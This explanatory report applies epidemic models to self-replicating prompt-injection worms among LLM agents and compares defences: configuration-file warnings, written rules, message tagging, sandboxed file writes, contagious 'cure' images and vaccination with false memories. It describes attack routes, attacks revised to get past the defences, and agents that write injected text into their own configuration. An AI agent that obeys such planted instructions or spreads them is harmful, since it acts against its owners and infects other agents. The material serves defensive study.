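In the earlier network of 100 agents, 90 have two contacts each and ten hubs have 22. If β/μ is 0.2, the reproduction number is 0.2 times the average of the squared number of contacts divided by the average number, or 0.2 × 52/4 = 2.6. If the protective measure works perfectly and the operator chooses agents at random, the operator has to protect 62 of them.

An agent's contribution to R grows with the square of its contacts, so the ten hubs account for 93% of R. Protecting seven of them is enough to bring R below one.

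Acquaintance immunization doesn't require a map of the network, which operators often lack. It picks agents at random and protects one random contact of each. In this network, 220 of the 400 link ends belong to hubs, so 55% of the picks select a hub. About 19 picks, which protect about 15 different agents, bring R below one.

These savings depend on hubs reading about as many agents as read them. Protecting a hub that reads few agents mainly guards against an attacker taking it over directly, which is the easiest way to overturn a convention. Where a fractional threshold makes hubs hard to convert, it could be better to protect the most easily influenced agents instead.

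### When contacts reinforce each other

With reinforcement, the share of a population that needs protection also depends on how many members are already infected. In *Immunization on Temporal Higher-Order Networks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated populations whose members meet in pairs and in groups of three. In a pair, one infected member can infect the other. In a group of three, a member can catch the infection from the group only if both others have it.

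As the researchers immunized more of the population at random, the infected share fell gradually and then dropped suddenly to zero. The drop came at a lower level of immunization if 1% of the population was infected when they intervened than if 60% was. At 33% immunized, an outbreak that was small at the time of intervention died out while a large one persisted, which is the hysteresis found in threshold models.

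The best people to protect also changed as the outbreak grew. If a share ρ of the population is infected, a pair has one infected and one susceptible member with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ). A group of three has two infected members and one susceptible with probability 3ρ²(1 − ρ). After multiplying by the infection rates for pairs and groups, β₁ and β₂, and dropping the common factor ρ(1 − ρ), someone who starts *a*₁ pair meetings and *a*₂ group meetings per unit of time contributes in proportion to

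2β₁*a*₁ + 3β₂ρ*a*₂.

In the score, a group meeting counts about a quarter as much as a pair meeting when 1% of the population is infected, and more than ten times as much when 40% is, given the infection rates in the main simulations. Protecting the people most active in pairs therefore worked better early on, while protecting those most active in groups worked better later. Ranking people by this score required the least immunization of the strategies Han and colleagues compared.

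Another trial used a version of acquaintance immunization in which randomly chosen people nominate a contact they often meet. Nominations based on pair meetings worked better at low infection levels, while those based on group meetings worked better at high levels. Switching between the two clearly beat random immunization but required immunizing more people than the full ranking did.

The pattern held in recorded face-to-face contacts between people, but nobody has tested it on AI agents. The equivalent for agents might be protecting those with many private conversations before those in busy group chats. Immunization in this model also cures anyone already infected, so an operator would have to protect each agent and clean its files.

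### A paragraph of warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to immunize agents by adding a paragraph to the end of an agent's configuration file. In it, they warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and told the agent to refuse any request both to do something and to pass the request on, and to help stop the spread. They used the first version they generated, without tuning it. In the chain of agents that forget between meetings, the paragraph stopped all four harmful or unwanted actions.

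The researchers then tried to adapt the infections to get past the warning. In 15 rounds of automatic revision against Claude Haiku 4.5, they tested more than 150 versions, and none spread more than one hop. A few agents carried out the action but refused to pass the infection on. One version of the advertisement spread one hop about 5% of the time.

According to the researchers, their infections could survive many hops only if they included an explicit request to be copied, and the warning targets that request. When a version left the request vague, agents stopped passing it on. An attack that got the model to ignore its configuration file might still work.

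In the chain, an infected agent infected about half of the clean agents it met, so R is 2.5 if it meets five. If the warning blocks every infection, the outbreak shrinks once more than 60% of agents have it. If the warning blocks 90% of infections, more than 67% of agents need it. When owners are slow to clean up, the warning may not be enough. If an infected agent makes 100 contacts before it is cleaned up, R is 50, and a warning that blocked 95% of infections would only reduce R to 2.5 even if every agent had it.

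In many meetings, warned agents also cured infected ones by persuading them to rewrite their configuration files without the infection. This could limit an outbreak even if owners never intervened. Suppose an infected agent infects 55% of the unwarned agents it meets, and a warned agent cures it in half of their meetings (an invented figure). If a share *v* of agents has the warning, each meeting an infected agent has leads to a new infection with probability 0.55(1 − *v*) and to a cure with probability 0.5*v*. Cures outnumber new infections once *v* is above 0.55/1.05, or about 52%.

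Some models may already hold beliefs that protect them. The researchers think Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaves as if it always had the warning paragraph. Prior beliefs also protected Banerjee and Moghaddas's sceptical agents and the better-informed agents in Niu and colleagues' test against ordinary falsehoods. The warning would probably not help against ordinary falsehoods, because an honest mistake contains no request to pass it on. General scepticism would help, but it could also make agents reject corrections.

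### Why written rules failed against AgentWorm

Written rules did much worse in *AgentWorm*, which took three sets of rules from public advice to OpenClaw users and tested each in 180 trials on four models. The weakest set urged general caution. The next added that outside text is data, not instructions, and the strongest also forbade the agent to change its own configuration files when outsiders ask. The table gives the attack's success rate, with the reproduction number at five contacts in the last column.

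| Route | No rules | General caution | Outside text is data | Configuration protected | R with strongest rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% | 1.25 |
| Add-on packages | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% | 2.50 |
| Messages from the infected agent | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% | 1.75 |
| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% | 1.85 |

Overall, the strongest rules reduced success from 65% to 37%, so *e* is 1 − 0.37/0.65 = 43%. Without rules, R is 5 × 0.65 = 3.25, and the formula gives 161% as the share of agents to immunize. Even if every agent had the rules, R would be 5 × 0.37 = 1.85 and the infection would grow. The rules still have some value, since they raise the threshold for growth from 1.5 to 2.7 contacts per infected agent.

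The true R is probably somewhat higher, because these success rates exclude agents that pass the text on without running its payload.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why one paragraph worked so well and the other rules so poorly:

- **Models.** Papadopoulos and colleagues tested adapted infections against Claude Haiku 4.5. The *AgentWorm* trials used Minimax M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, which may follow such rules less reliably.
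- **Routes.** The infections in the chain arrived only as messages. The rules against *AgentWorm* were weakest for add-on packages, which an agent installs through a procedure it has reason to trust. But 35% of attacks by message also succeeded, so the route can't explain the whole gap.
- **Location.** In the failed *AgentWorm* defences, the model often read the rule and the attack's text in the same configuration file, treated them as equally authoritative, and followed the text because it gave more concrete steps. This explains why an infected agent stays infected, but not why it accepted the text in the first place.
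- **Content.** The warning paragraph describes self-replication, which every such infection needs. The other rules describe suspicious sources and forbidden changes, so an attack can look like a legitimate exception.

Testing the warning paragraph on the *AgentWorm* models would help separate these explanations.

### Labels on messages

Lee and Tiwari tested source tagging, in which the software puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiving agent can tell another agent's text from a request by its user. On its own, tagging cut the attack's success by only 5%. The label identifies the sender but includes no instructions for handling the message.

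Tagging worked much better when combined with other defenses. No attack succeeded when the researchers also marked agents' text with a special symbol. The symbol alone blocked every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after the researchers adapted the attack to it. Combining tagging with an instruction never to change the user's request let 3% of attacks through, and combining it with a repeat of the user's request after each agent's message let 16% through.

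These trials used handwritten attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari expect automatically generated attacks to get past some of the defences.

### Controls outside the model

An operator can also restrict what an agent can do, regardless of the model's output. In *AgentWorm*, blocking commands stopped the payloads, but agents still stored the injected text in 75% of trials, compared with 79% without the restriction, which made them asymptomatic carriers. They could still store it because OpenClaw writes files through a different tool from the one that runs commands.

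Isolating file writes reduced storage and spread to zero. The agent works in a temporary container, and the software discards any changes to the agent's configuration file when the session ends, so the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But isolation also discards changes the owner wants to keep, and it can't stop an idea from spreading within one long session, as ideas did in the coding team.

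Very few owners seem to use these protections. In April 2026, the researchers collected the OpenClaw configuration files they could find on GitHub and managed to parse 82 of them.

| Control | Files that enabled it |
|---|---|
| Isolation of file writes | 0 of 82 |
| Restrictions on commands | 3 of 82 |
| Checks on who can contact the agent | 51 of 82 |

Checks on contacts don't help when the infection comes from an agent already allowed in. Public files may not be typical, since careful owners may be less likely to publish theirs. Convenience seems to be one reason owners loosen their settings. One owner reported that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, then loosened the setting. Written rules protecting the configuration file were also rare. *AgentWorm* reports in one place that fewer than five of 393 public templates had them, and in another that none did.

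Locking only the configuration file is a milder option. In the chain Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, agents that had stored the infection elsewhere infected only 17% of their partners. With five contacts per agent, R would be 0.85, just below the threshold of 1. But these agents may have been less convinced to begin with, and an attacker could adapt to the lock.

An infection can also be stored in many other places. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, analysed the source code of three agent frameworks and found 31 files or stores that an agent could write to and that were later fed back to the model. The frameworks presented the contents of 26 of them as part of the user's request, and agents obeyed text planted in these more often than text planted in the ones loaded as background instructions.

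Zha and Wang's defence targets attacks in which an agent stores outside text, reads it again later, and then does something risky. The defence seals configuration files, keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory, and removes risky abilities after the agent has read outside text. They prove that an infection can't complete this sequence if the software enforces their rules, and they report that the defence blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated and left ordinary work intact. The proof covers spread through stored files and depends on the software tracking which text came from outside.

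### A contagious cure

An operator who controls only a few agents can use them to spread protection to the others. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cowpox* against the infectious image from *Agent Smith*. They gave four of 128 agents (about 3%) a way to detect harmful output and create a cure. The cure is another image, which agents choose over the infected one and which leads to normal answers. Agents then pass it on in their usual conversations.

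Over 95% of infected agents recovered. By round 50, at most about 3% of agents were behaving abnormally, compared with 94–99% without the cure. But the cure came too late to prevent most infections, because a protected agent had to encounter the infected image before it could make one. About 90% of agents produced harmful output at some point. With 16 protected agents instead of four, the cure appeared sooner and the peak fell to about 40%.

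The cure wins if it converts infected agents faster than the infection converts cured ones. Suppose every agent carries one of the two images. A cured agent that shares its image cures an infected partner with probability ε, and an infected agent reinfects a cured partner with probability η. The cured share *c* then changes at the rate

d*c*/dt = ½(ε − η)*c*(1 − *c*).

If ε is 0.8 and η is 0.1, a cure that starts with 3% of agents reaches half of all agents in about ten rounds. The detector doesn't need to be very accurate, because protected agents usually see the infected image several times. In the experiments, the detector was wrong in 11–15% of tests.

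The cure is worrying because it spreads in almost the same way as the attack. It enters agents whose owners never agreed to it, and a mistaken or malicious "cure" could use the same route. The cure also made agents' conversations repetitive, because they tended to pick the same one or two cure images. An attacker can also build on the cure. When Wu and colleagues released a new infection made from the cure image, it caused a second, smaller outbreak.

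The protection also fades when newer images push the cure out of an agent's album. The trials used one small model and one simulated environment, and the method depends on how agents choose images. Warned agents also spread a cure when they talk infected agents out of an idea, but recipients can question their messages.

### The cost of vaccination

Agents need to act on each other's messages to cooperate, so making them resist malicious instructions can also make them cooperate less well. Peigné-Lefebvre, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using a team of agents in a simulated chemical plant. They "vaccinated" agents with false memories of having handled malicious messages safely, and also tried general safety instructions. Both methods reduced the spread of malicious instructions but tended to make the agents collaborate less well.

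The warning paragraph might have a similar drawback. A genuine security notice may ask an agent to install a fix and tell its colleagues, and such a request has the same form as an infection. Before using the warning widely, an operator should test whether agents still pass on legitimate requests.

### Links between groups

The immunization formula uses one R for the whole population, which can hide the links that sustain an outbreak. Suppose each infected agent, whether an office assistant or a coding agent, infects an average of 0.6 assistants and 0.5 coding agents. If the two groups were separate, the infection would die out in both, because the reproduction number within each is below one. When the groups are connected, each infected agent causes an average of 1.1 new infections, so the outbreak can grow.

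For any two groups, let *a* and *d* be the reproduction numbers within them, and *b* and *c* the average numbers of infections that an agent in one group causes in the other. The combined reproduction number is the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two matrix of these numbers:

R = (*a* + *d*)/2 + √[((*a* − *d*)/2)² + *bc*].

R depends on the cross-links only through the product *bc*, so cutting transmission in one direction can be enough to bring R below 1. In the example, if coding agents infect half as many assistants, R falls from 1.10 to 0.94. An operator could do this by filtering what assistants read from coding agents, without changing either group internally.

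*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a similar example. Each group has a reproduction number below one on its own, but the links between them raise the combined number to 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside and making infections less persistent lowers it to 0.381. The values are invented, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how well such controls work in practice.

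### Mixing models

Running several models could protect a network if an attack works well on only some of them. Suppose an attack infects 80% of the agents it reaches on one model and 10% on each of three other models. If each infected agent contacts three others, R is 2.4 when every agent runs the vulnerable model, but 0.83 when the four models are evenly mixed. R would still be 2.4 within a team whose agents all run the vulnerable model.

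The *AgentWorm* trials without defences suggest that the benefit depends on the route.

| Route | Minimax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 | Nemotron | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 66% | 73% | 39% | 42% | 37% |
| Add-on packages | 91% | 89% | 90% | 87% | 53% |
| Messages from the infected agent | 96% | 71% | 39% | 39% | 31% |

Mixing these models would help a network of Minimax agents resist infected messages, but would do little against packages, which succeeded almost equally often on four of the five models. An operator who knew which model was most resistant would do better against these attacks by using it everywhere. The advantage of a mixture is that it would limit the damage from an attack that happened to work well on that model.

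Papadopoulos and colleagues expect ideas to survive less well in a mixed population, but they haven't tested this. A mixture could instead help an infection persist, because the most susceptible agents would keep exposing the others.

### Early and late correction

Delay leaves more agents to clean up under either kind of contagion. In the *AgentWorm* projection with 5% clearance, infections almost quadruple each cycle at first, so waiting two cycles leaves about 15 times as many infected agents. The share of agents that needs immunization doesn't change with delay under simple contagion, but it rises when there is reinforcement, so a measure that would have worked in the first week may fail in the second.

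A single clean-up rarely lasts unless it also immunizes the agents. If an operator resets 90% of infected agents and each agent still infected infects 2.5 others, the infection returns to its former size in two or three generations. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that an operator would have to reset most infected agents at once to prevent this, unless a warning or similar measure protects them afterwards.

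Acting early also has a drawback, because the operator has less evidence. A false alarm matters little if it only leads to adding a paragraph to a configuration file, but much more if it leads to wiping the memories of agents in the middle of their work. An operator might therefore reasonably warn agents at the first suspicious message and wait for confirmation before resetting them.
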